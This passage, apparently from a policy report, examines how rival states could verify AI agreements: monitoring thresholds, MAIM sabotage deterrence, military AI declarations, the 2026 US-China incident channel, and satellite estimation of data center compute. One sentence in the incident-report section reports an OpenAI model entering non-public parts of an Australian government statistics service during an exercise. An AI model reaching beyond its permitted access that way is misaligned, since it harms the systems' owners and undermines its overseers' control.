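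Some invented numbers show how sensitive the monitoring requirement is to the chance that arming succeeds. Let S be 20, G be 100 and k be 2. If a round of arming has a 10 percent chance of success, monitoring has to catch at least a third of the failed attempts. If the chance is 20 percent, monitoring has to catch at least seven eighths of them. Small increases in how quickly a state could break out of an agreement therefore require much better monitoring, which is a serious problem in AI because progress can come in jumps.

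Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*. A *security requirement* sets a maximum, beyond which the watching state would learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit what it has seen, than to keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no amount of access will satisfy both sides.

In Iraq, inspections that could uncover weapons work could also expose Saddam Hussein to attack. Inspectors had to enter his palaces, which were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also had to question the staff of his Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programs and guarded his life. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings captured after the invasion, he and his officials discuss whether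 the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials were mostly unaware of this concern and took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their progress. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s therefore limited large warships without any inspections. No such agreement covered aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. The United States didn't want inspectors because it feared Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

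The agreement that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1987 shows how negotiators can widen the gap between the minimum openness needed to reassure a rival and the maximum a state can allow without harm. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept them itself because they would have let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories. It settled for access to one production site and a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also changed their minds about inspection, as they came to suspect that the army's objections protected incompetence more than military strength. Both sides understood that some violations could escape notice.

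Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how many other negotiations failed for the same reason. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks can block an agreement because each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other's hawks.

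A large AI cluster is big and slow to build, like a battleship, but it can switch between civilian and military work, like an aircraft factory. Daley draws a similar comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, between missile silos, which are fixed and unmistakable, and a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places advanced computing between the two. Coe and Vaynman expect less risk where inspectors visit civilian firms with no role in national security, so private ownership ought to make inspection somewhat easier. But AI firms' methods are among the secrets a rival most wants.

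Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns agreements that limit arms, which a regime of mutual observation would not do. Such a regime would still expose the host to the same risks. Its benefits would be smaller, because neither side would save money by giving up weapons, so states should be willing to reveal fewer secrets to get it. One remedy Coe and Vaynman discuss is a third party that inspects everything and reports only whether the state has complied. This works if both sides trust the third party to be impartial and discreet, but they might not, given Iraq's experience with the CIA.

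### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley accepts that satellites and automated analysis could ease the problem by finding more from a distance, so that fewer inspectors need to go inside. But Daley argues the same software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the host handed it over.

Suppose a state reports only how busy its declared chips were each week. A rival's analyst could work out from a series of these reports how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Patterns of outages would show how reliable the country's computing is. The analyst might learn when the next military model is due by combining the reports with data on power consumption, job advertisements, scientific publications and shipments of parts. The reporting state also has to consider that its rival will keep the data and study it again in five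 years with better AI.

Daley then describes a loop through which a better monitoring system can leave less room for agreement than a worse one. A host that fears such inferences provides less data, which leaves the rival less sure that the host is complying. The rival improves its analysis to make up for the gap, which gives the host more reason to fear what its data might reveal. The host now judges each request by the worst that could come of it, while the rival asks for more. Domestic opponents of the agreement speed this up by treating every remaining doubt as proof that verification is inadequate.

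Daley's answer is a requirement he calls *filterability*. The system has to separate the fact to be checked, such as whether a run stayed below a limit, from everything else in the data, because inspectors' promises to ignore the rest aren't enough. The host also has to be able to verify what the inspectors collected and kept, and whom they told. The missile sensor of 1987 came close to this for one narrow question. For AI, engineers are working on ways to prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but Daley considers it conjecture that these would hold up against a hostile state. He expects filterability to slow the loop but not stop it, partly because no agreement can control what a state infers from its own intelligence.

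Daley's loop is a theoretical argument rather than an observed pattern, and Cold War history partly contradicts it. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded a few years later, because satellite monitoring had improved in between. But satellites let each side see for itself, without asking the other for anything more, so the loop should be strongest where the evidence has to come from the host's own records, as most of it does inside an AI data center.

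### Deterrence that depends on seeing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which transparency would help states threaten each other's AI projects. Each side would sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to wreck a rival's project before it is finished, so it has to know what the project is and how far along it is.

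Espionage would supply much of that knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and they favor building data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, sum up the aim as keeping rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other".

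Most of the critics doubt that states can see each other's AI progress clearly. In his AI Frontiers article, Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress when a new algorithm can matter as much, that laboratories are too numerous and scattered to watch, and that a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. A state that sees ambiguous signs must then either wait and risk being dominated or attack what may be a harmless project. Each side knows that the other faces this choice, so both have a reason to strike first. Arnold adds that a spy with enough access to judge a rival's progress also has enough access to steal its technology.

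A recursion, in which AI systems automate AI research, is especially hard for outside observers to use as a trigger for action. A data center where thousands of AI systems do research may draw the same power and give off the same heat as one that answers questions from the public. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that progress toward full automation is gradual, so a state could move closer in small steps without giving its rival a clear point at which to act.

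MIRI also finds the plan circular. States are supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a line, but without inspections they can't tell whether it has crossed the line. They could avoid this problem by threatening other things the rival values, but that would be close to blackmail and far more dangerous. Even successful sabotage may only delay a project, since developers keep earlier copies of a model and can restart from them. In war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both programs continued at a slower pace.

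The threat may also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope the threat isn't carried out. The blogger thezvi points to North Korea, which bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

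Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would carry many of these dangers, with or without their plan. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack anyway, and agreed warnings and inspections would at least give them alternatives. They cite projections that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, while Arnold considers the possibility of days or hours. They don't think a trigger has to be precise, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without defining which attack would bring what response. They answer Rehman and colleagues that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because it steers a rival away from the riskiest methods and forces it to spend money on protection. They also argue that states won't accept inspection without a strong motive, which fear of sabotage could provide.

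The reply about motive is the best of these, because appeals to good will have produced very little inspection. But Hendrycks and Khoja also repeat a mistake made over Iraq. They write that if a state fortifies its project and shrugs off demands for transparency, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. American officials drew that inference when Saddam Hussein refused access, though he did so to hide his bedroom and his bodyguards. A state that fears sabotage also has an obvious innocent reason to refuse inspectors from the country threatening it.

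MAIM also conflicts with the security requirement. Coe and Vaynman's host opens up on the understanding that its rival will gain little from attacking, but under MAIM the host has to remain easy to attack, and everything it discloses makes an attack easier. Two proposals from researchers at RAND, an American research organization, favor resilience instead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the whole AI industry better able to survive an attack. A state whose program can survive the loss of any one building can more safely tell others where the buildings are. Its rivals might not be reassured, though. Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy fortification as a possible sign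 of a bid for dominance.

MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in large data centers. This would hold back harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones, but it would make violations easier to detect. In the example above, the chance that observers catch a violation might rise from 30 percent to 80 percent.

### When a leader would accept warning

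Dodge and Hochberg want the United States, as the leader in AI, to stay out of any AI agreement. They believe that China favors such agreements because it is behind and intends to cheat, and that American courts would hold the United States to rules that the Chinese Communist Party would ignore. They want Washington to move as fast as possible and deny China chips and manufacturing tools.

Daley thinks a leader might accept mutual warning if it doubted that its lead would last, expected development to continue on both sides, and thought an emergency response to a surprise would be worse than losing the benefits of secrecy. The doubt about the lead matters most. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who criticized MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, have argued that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja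 answer that recursion could turn such a gap into an enormous one. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, the leader could be behind next year and would then benefit from a promise of warning, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a lead of a few months might be worth more to it than that protection.

The leader also has to consider that a frightened rival could rush its own systems into service or attack the leader's data centers. Since 2026, nobody can dismiss such an attack as fanciful. If advance notice of a training run makes either response much less likely, the leader may gain from giving it even if it learns nothing in return. It will gain less from openness if it already knows a good deal about its rival from its own intelligence, as the United States did under Open Skies.

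The weaker side is not always willing to be inspected. Britain refused inspection between the wars because it was weak. Daley supposes that a state which is behind may welcome warning, and it probably would welcome warning about others, but under a mutual exchange it would have to reveal its own position too. A Chinese government that had exaggerated its progress in AI, or an American one whose military models worked badly, might prefer to keep its rival uncertain.

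## What states could declare about their military AI

A state can simply tell a rival about its military AI. It can make such a declaration without letting foreigners into a data center or installing sensors, and so far American and Chinese diplomacy on military AI has consisted of little besides declarations. The parties still have to agree on who reports what to whom, by when, and what a government can do when it doubts a report.

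European armies have followed disclosure rules for decades under the Vienna Document, an agreement that Miotto proposes as a starting point for military AI. Every December, each state sends the others a description of its forces, including its troops and major weapons. It must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and it must invite observers if the exercise has at least 13,000 troops. A government that notices unusual military activity can demand an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply.

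States have both fudged these reports and withheld them. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for an exercise called Zapad, just below the number that would have required them to invite observers. Western officials put the true figure several times higher. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces massing near its border. Russia did not reply within the 48 hours allowed and invaded less than two weeks later. Other governments could take the silence as a warning, but the procedure gave them no way to stop the invasion.

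For AI, it is less clear who should do the reporting. A defense ministry can describe its own weapons and exercises, but private companies own most of the large American data centers and train models that the armed forces then adapt. The US government would need a law or contracts requiring those companies to hand over their figures before it could share them. A state could report confidentially to one rival, which limits what third countries learn, or publish the report, which gives journalists, researchers and the state's own employees a chance to notice inaccuracies.

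### Several meanings of transparency

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada described confusion over the word "transparency" in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, and this confusion has practical effects. In 2023 the United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. It calls for methods, data and designs that are transparent to a state's own defense personnel, who should be able to audit them. This may make the systems safer, but rivals learn nothing from it. The endorsing states also agree to release information about how they carry out the declaration, but each decides how much is appropriate.

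Two governments could both promise "transparency" in good faith and disagree from the start about what they owe each other, because the word has more than one meaning. Computer scientists use it for a model whose inner workings people can follow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used it differently in September 2026, when he called it important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. He was explaining an American proposal that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

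*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, lists specific steps states could take. These include talks between academics and between armed forces, a code of conduct, and openness about testing. The paper also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, ways of marking such vehicles, and areas that states would keep them out of. Horowitz and Scharre also want states to pledge that humans will control every nuclear launch decision and that no uncrewed vehicle will carry a nuclear warhead. Most of these steps concern how systems behave rather than how many a state has, so they would do little to reassure a rival that fears a secret build-up.

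In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) divides the risks into failures of the technology, such as unsafe or hackable systems and operators who misjudge them, and dangers between states, namely miscalculation, escalation and the spread of the technology. This division is useful for judging which concerns a proposed declaration would address. For example, a report on testing would address concerns that a rival's systems will malfunction, while a count of chips would address concerns about how capable they are.

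### From doctrine to training runs

Doctrine and rules on human control are the least revealing things to declare. They address the fear that a rival has given machines the power to start or widen a war. The Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons, in its 2023 version, requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase gives an enemy almost no useful information, because it doesn't reveal whether a person approves each shot or several hundred targets at once. A more exact rule would be more reassuring, but it would also give an enemy more to exploit. If a navy announced that its drone boats never fire without a human order, an enemy would know to jam the radio link first.

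Declarations about *review and testing* address the fear that a rival is rushing unreliable systems into service. A state could describe who has to approve a new system, what conditions the tests cover and what happens after a failure. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to review new weapons, but not to publish the reviews. Describing the procedure reveals little that an enemy could use. The Lawfare proposal to exchange test results would put states at far more risk, because an enemy who learns that a targeting program fails to recognize vehicles in snow can wait for snow to move its vehicles.

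Notice of *exercises with autonomous systems* would keep a rival from mistaking a drill for an attack. The Vienna Document's thresholds are based on numbers of troops and heavy weapons, so an exercise with 2,000 drones and 300 operators would not reach any of them. States would need a new threshold, perhaps the number of uncrewed vehicles operating together. Advance notice would also let the rival plan when to send ships and aircraft to record how the drones move and what radio signals they use, though a large exercise would probably attract some of that attention anyway.

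#### Incident reports

Horowitz and Scharre model *incident reports* on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed and crowded each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement forbade captains to simulate attacks on the other side's ships and required them to use recognized signals when maneuvering nearby, but it did not limit the size of either navy. The navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés in Moscow and Washington, and delegations met every year to review what had gone wrong.

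An agreement on autonomous vehicles would have to deal with unintended incidents. When a crewed ship comes too close to another, the other captain can radio its bridge to ask why. An uncrewed boat may come too close because of a faulty sensor, and nobody is on board to answer. The parties could agree on how such craft should behave near each other and on whom to call when one breaks those rules.

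The 1972 reports were hard to falsify because both crews had seen the incident. Often only one side sees an AI incident. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. An AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) places the episode during the war in the region. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Huxiu notes that the Pentagon declined to comment.

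If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese leaders might well have believed that the United States had deliberately chosen to confront China. A prompt report through an agreed channel could have corrected that belief, but it would also have revealed that the United States was watching Chinese cargo in the area and that its analysts had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Because the operation never took place, the United States had good reason not to disclose any of this.

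It is unclear whether this was an AI incident, because The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to an analyst, while Huxiu blames the chatbot. A channel that carries only AI incidents needs a rule for errors to which both a person and a program contribute, and most errors will probably be of this kind.

Accidents involving civilian AI raise the same problem. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). If an American model did that to a Chinese ministry, officials there could easily mistake it for espionage or the start of a cyberattack.

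#### Numbers, sites and training runs

Declaring the *classes and numbers of deployed systems* would counter exaggerated estimates of a rival's strength. States already report some weapons to the UN's voluntary arms register, which has a category that includes armed drones, but it mainly covers imports and exports and doesn't record what software a drone runs. However, a yearly count would let a rival work out production rates by subtracting one year's figure from the next. The count's value also depends on how the classes are defined. If "autonomous" describes a software setting, a state can reclassify a thousand drones overnight, and inspectors would struggle to check the claim.

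A list of *sites and chip inventories* would address the fear of a secret build-up. It might give the address of each large data center, the number and type of its chips, and whether the armed forces use it. But an enemy could use it as a target list. India and Pakistan accept a similar risk with their nuclear installations. They promised in a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites the agreement covers. Neither side inspects the other's list. A state has some incentive to declare a site, because the agreement doesn't protect undeclared ones. A similar promise for data centers would be harder to keep, since some of them would be running an enemy's targeting software during a war.

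Advance notice of *large training runs* reveals the most, because it concerns capabilities a state is about to gain. A 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires each to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, which is enough to prevent a test from looking like an attack. With a training run, states fear finding out too late to respond, so the notice would have to come weeks ahead. A rival would learn from it roughly when the next model will be ready, how much the state is spending, and when and where to attempt a theft.

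Governments have asked companies for similar information. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. European Union law requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations, but exempts AI that serves only military purposes. A rule requiring rival states to notify each other of training runs would have to cover civilian runs too, or a defense ministry could avoid it by adapting a model that a company had trained.

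Detailed declarations are easier to check than vague ones because their figures can contradict each other. If a state declares 50,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example and then announces a 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations, it has made a mistake or lied, because those chips can perform at most about 3.9 × 10^26 operations in that time. A careful liar would keep the figures consistent, but would also have to make chip purchases and electricity use match them. The table gives illustrative reporting dates and the evidence that might expose a false report even without inspectors.

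| Declaration | When a state might report | What could expose a false report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules on human control | Once, then after each change | Leaked orders, conduct in war |
| Review and testing | Yearly | Accidents, whistleblowers |
| Exercises | 42 days ahead | Ships, aircraft and satellites nearby |
| Incidents | Within hours | The other side's own records, if it was present |
| Classes and numbers | Yearly | Captured systems, export sales |
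| Sites and chips | Yearly, and when a site opens | Power use, sales records, satellite images |
| Training runs | Weeks ahead | A mismatch with declared chips, an unexpectedly capable model |

### What governments have agreed

Existing practice falls almost entirely in the top rows of the table. In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement usefully names both a weapon and a decision, but it doesn't require either state to report anything. United Nations General Assembly resolution 80/58, from December 2025, provides for informal discussions on military AI in Geneva during 2026, but it doesn't require states to declare anything either.

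The 2026 talks added incident reports to what states might declare. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, two days after CNN's report about the ship. Huxiu infers a connection from the dates but acknowledges that neither government has drawn one. Two days is very little time to devise a diplomatic proposal, so the report may at most have made an existing idea easier to win support for. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI, held as part of the trade consultations.

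Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a standing AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House text uses "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". ABC News adds that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, since the military would hear about a malfunctioning drone first.

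EconoTimes reported in mid-November that neither the United States nor China had said who would staff the AI channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what the recipient of an alert should do. According to Huxiu, the two countries still disagree about who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and China doesn't want the United States to set that definition alone. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes summarizes, fears that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

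A channel also works only if both sides are willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) urges Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis. The American and Soviet navies built this habit through yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but nothing published about the AI channel provides for similar meetings.

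#### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, reported by Lawder and Chiacu, he said only that a person has to take part before either country starts a "major military operation". The first version would require a person to be involved when a drone chooses its next target during a battle, while the second would let the drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the operation.

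The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for communication on the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even the broad version would not have prevented the scare over the Chinese ship, because humans took part at every stage and still nearly boarded the vessel before one of them checked the evidence.

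The separate AI dialogue was due that same month, but there is no public record that it took place. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced it in September, and Huxiu expected it to be held in Shenzhen. On 17 November EconoTimes could find no date for it, and a week later a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it as upcoming. As of 5 December neither government appears to have published a result or any evidence that the incident channel is working. Officials may have held the exchange during the trade talks, as they did in September, or decided that the leaders' meeting fulfilled the promise. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

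### What a report is worth when nobody checks it

Lonergan's assessment, published two weeks before Shenzhen, still applies. She points out that the dialogue and the channel include no means of verification or enforcement, and that they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Both governments have reason to want such measures. Lonergan notes that China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

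How much an unchecked declaration should reassure a rival depends on whether a state with something to hide would make it too. Take again the state that puts the chance of secret preparation at 30 percent and mobilizes above 20. Suppose that 90 percent of innocent rivals would make a certain declaration. If 90 percent of guilty ones would make it as well, hearing it changes nothing. If only 60 percent of guilty rivals would risk the lie, the chance of preparation falls to

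(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.18 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 22 percent,

which is still too high. If only 40 percent would risk it, the figure is 16 percent and the state stands down, although nobody has inspected anything.

A general promise of human control belongs with the first case, because any government can make it at no risk. A dated list of sites and chips is closer to the last. Falsifying it would require many officials to take part, and a defector, a satellite image or a supplier's records might disprove one of its many entries. But a government can file detailed reports and still deceive other states. From 1987 the Soviet Union sent other states yearly reports on its biological laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention, while running an enormous secret weapons program that Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

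A refusal to declare is harder to interpret. With the last set of figures, a rival that refuses is guilty 72 percent of the time. A government that reasoned this way about Iraq would have drawn the wrong conclusion, because Saddam Hussein had other reasons for secrecy. States could reduce this problem by starting with items that an innocent government has little reason to withhold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in EconoTimes, suggests limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details.

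Unchecked reports are most useful when a rival can already see an event but doesn't know what it means. If a drone boat strays across a line, a model turns up in a government network, or a thousand uncrewed aircraft take off near a border, an immediate explanation gives the rival something to compare with its own evidence before it reacts. Declarations about things the rival can't see are less reassuring by themselves, but they help its analysts. A list of data centers can't prove that no others exist. However, if a satellite then photographs a large one that isn't on the list, the analysts know where to look harder, and their government can ask about it.

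## Observing data centers from aircraft and satellites

If a government discloses a list of its data centers, a rival can check the large entries without anyone's permission, because a large AI data center is easy to photograph. The main hall is a big, low building with a flat roof, often white to reflect the sun. It resembles a warehouse, but has machinery around it for bringing in electricity and removing heat instead of trucks and loading bays. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, describes what to look for.

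Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the walls. Cooling towers are large blocks with a few fans several meters across, while air-cooled chillers are boxes the size of a shipping container with many small fans. Backup generators are thin rectangles without fans, lined up in rows along the hall. Power from the grid arrives through a substation. In the United States this is an open gray lot of transformers and steel frames, sometimes with visible power lines, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building. Some sites have their own gas turbines, which analysts recognize by the round exhaust stacks.

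Aircraft and satellites can see even more while a data center is being built. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, close the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and the substations. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so a rival that looks regularly gets long warning of new capacity. Before the roof goes on, the rival may also be able to work out from the floor how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

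Photographs can also expose exaggeration. The Emirati company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a data center in Ajman, and a satellite image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but parts of the foundations had still been missing less than three weeks earlier, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Photographs could likewise expose a state that overstated its progress to worry a rival.

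### What each sensor adds

Ordinary optical images are cheap and easy to buy, at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. A resolution of 50 centimeters is enough to recognize most of the equipment, but counting the fans on a chiller takes 30 centimeters or finer, which the camera limit in the 1992 treaty would only just have allowed. Optical cameras need daylight and a clear sky. They are much better for following construction than for showing whether a finished site is running, since the outside of a finished building hardly changes.

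Infrared sensors can help with that second question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips and cooling never stop. In December 2025 a British company, SatVu (2025), published a thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. It shows which chillers and transformers were working. But the site is a bitcoin mine, so heat alone doesn't identify AI. The image is also weak evidence of how reliably the method works, because it is a single example chosen by a company that sells such images. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, it came from the archive of a satellite whose camera had since failed. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026.

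Radar could track construction at a site that clouds often hide from optical satellites. Metal frames and fences reflect radar well, but it doesn't measure heat. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar monitoring of data centers as a subject for future research.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which none of these sensors record. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the power plant of Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They used a NASA satellite that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour, though each of its pixels covers several square kilometers. To make the plume visible, they rotated the readings so that the wind always blew the same way, averaged two weeks at a time, and subtracted the pollution that Memphis had before the turbines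 arrived. After February 2026 the plant emitted about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the rate implied by its permit for permanent turbines. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that many of them were not yet running. Emissions are better evidence of activity than a photograph of the turbines. But this method could not have detected the plume at the permitted level, so a state could defeat it with ordinary pollution controls.

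### From fans to chips

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses such clues to estimate computing capacity. Its *Methodology* starts with news reports, company announcements and permits, which usually narrow the search to a city or county. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Searching for one data center sometimes reveals others nearby.

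Next they count the cooling units and estimate what each can handle from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. They fitted this relationship to the specifications of hundreds of products. The power that goes to the computing equipment, or IT power, is then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The last term accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) from these figures. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

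To get from power to chips, the researchers need to know which chips are inside, and no photograph shows that. They infer it from who owns the site, when it opened, and which chips that company had been buying about three months earlier. The count is

chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × about 1.74),

where the factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server, the network and other equipment.

Omaha is one of only two sites where Epoch AI could compare its estimate with a known cooling capacity, and both estimates matched almost perfectly. In other cases it had a different reference value, such as power calculated from a reported number of chips, and the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of those values. The researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference values, so these comparisons somewhat overstate its accuracy. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor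 of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a far larger error. When the researchers mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Documents catch many mistakes made in interpreting aerial and satellite images. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and researchers settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares the site's cooling and turbines with the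 owner's stock market filing. In June 2026 the filing implied about 830 MW for the servers, while the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW.

#### An estimate with fewer documents

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a harder case, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, China, with three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings. They left out one group because it has so few cooling towers that it probably doesn't house powerful AI chips. The four finished buildings in the other groups have enough cooling for 286 MW. Three of them appeared to be running, since some images showed colored "ghosts" on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades move during the shot, and another showed water vapor above a tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also counts cars parked in front of a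 building as a sign that it had opened.

The rest of the calculation depends on information from the ground. The researchers reduced the capacity by about a quarter because only 76 percent of the computer racks in the area were reportedly in use, and they inferred the chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated that about 113,000 chips were in operation, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that serves as the usual unit. Their 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, an almost fourfold range even with sharp images of a known site.

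The next table gives the five largest sites in the world by power, according to Epoch AI, with two Chinese sites for comparison.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | Equivalent in H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
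| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
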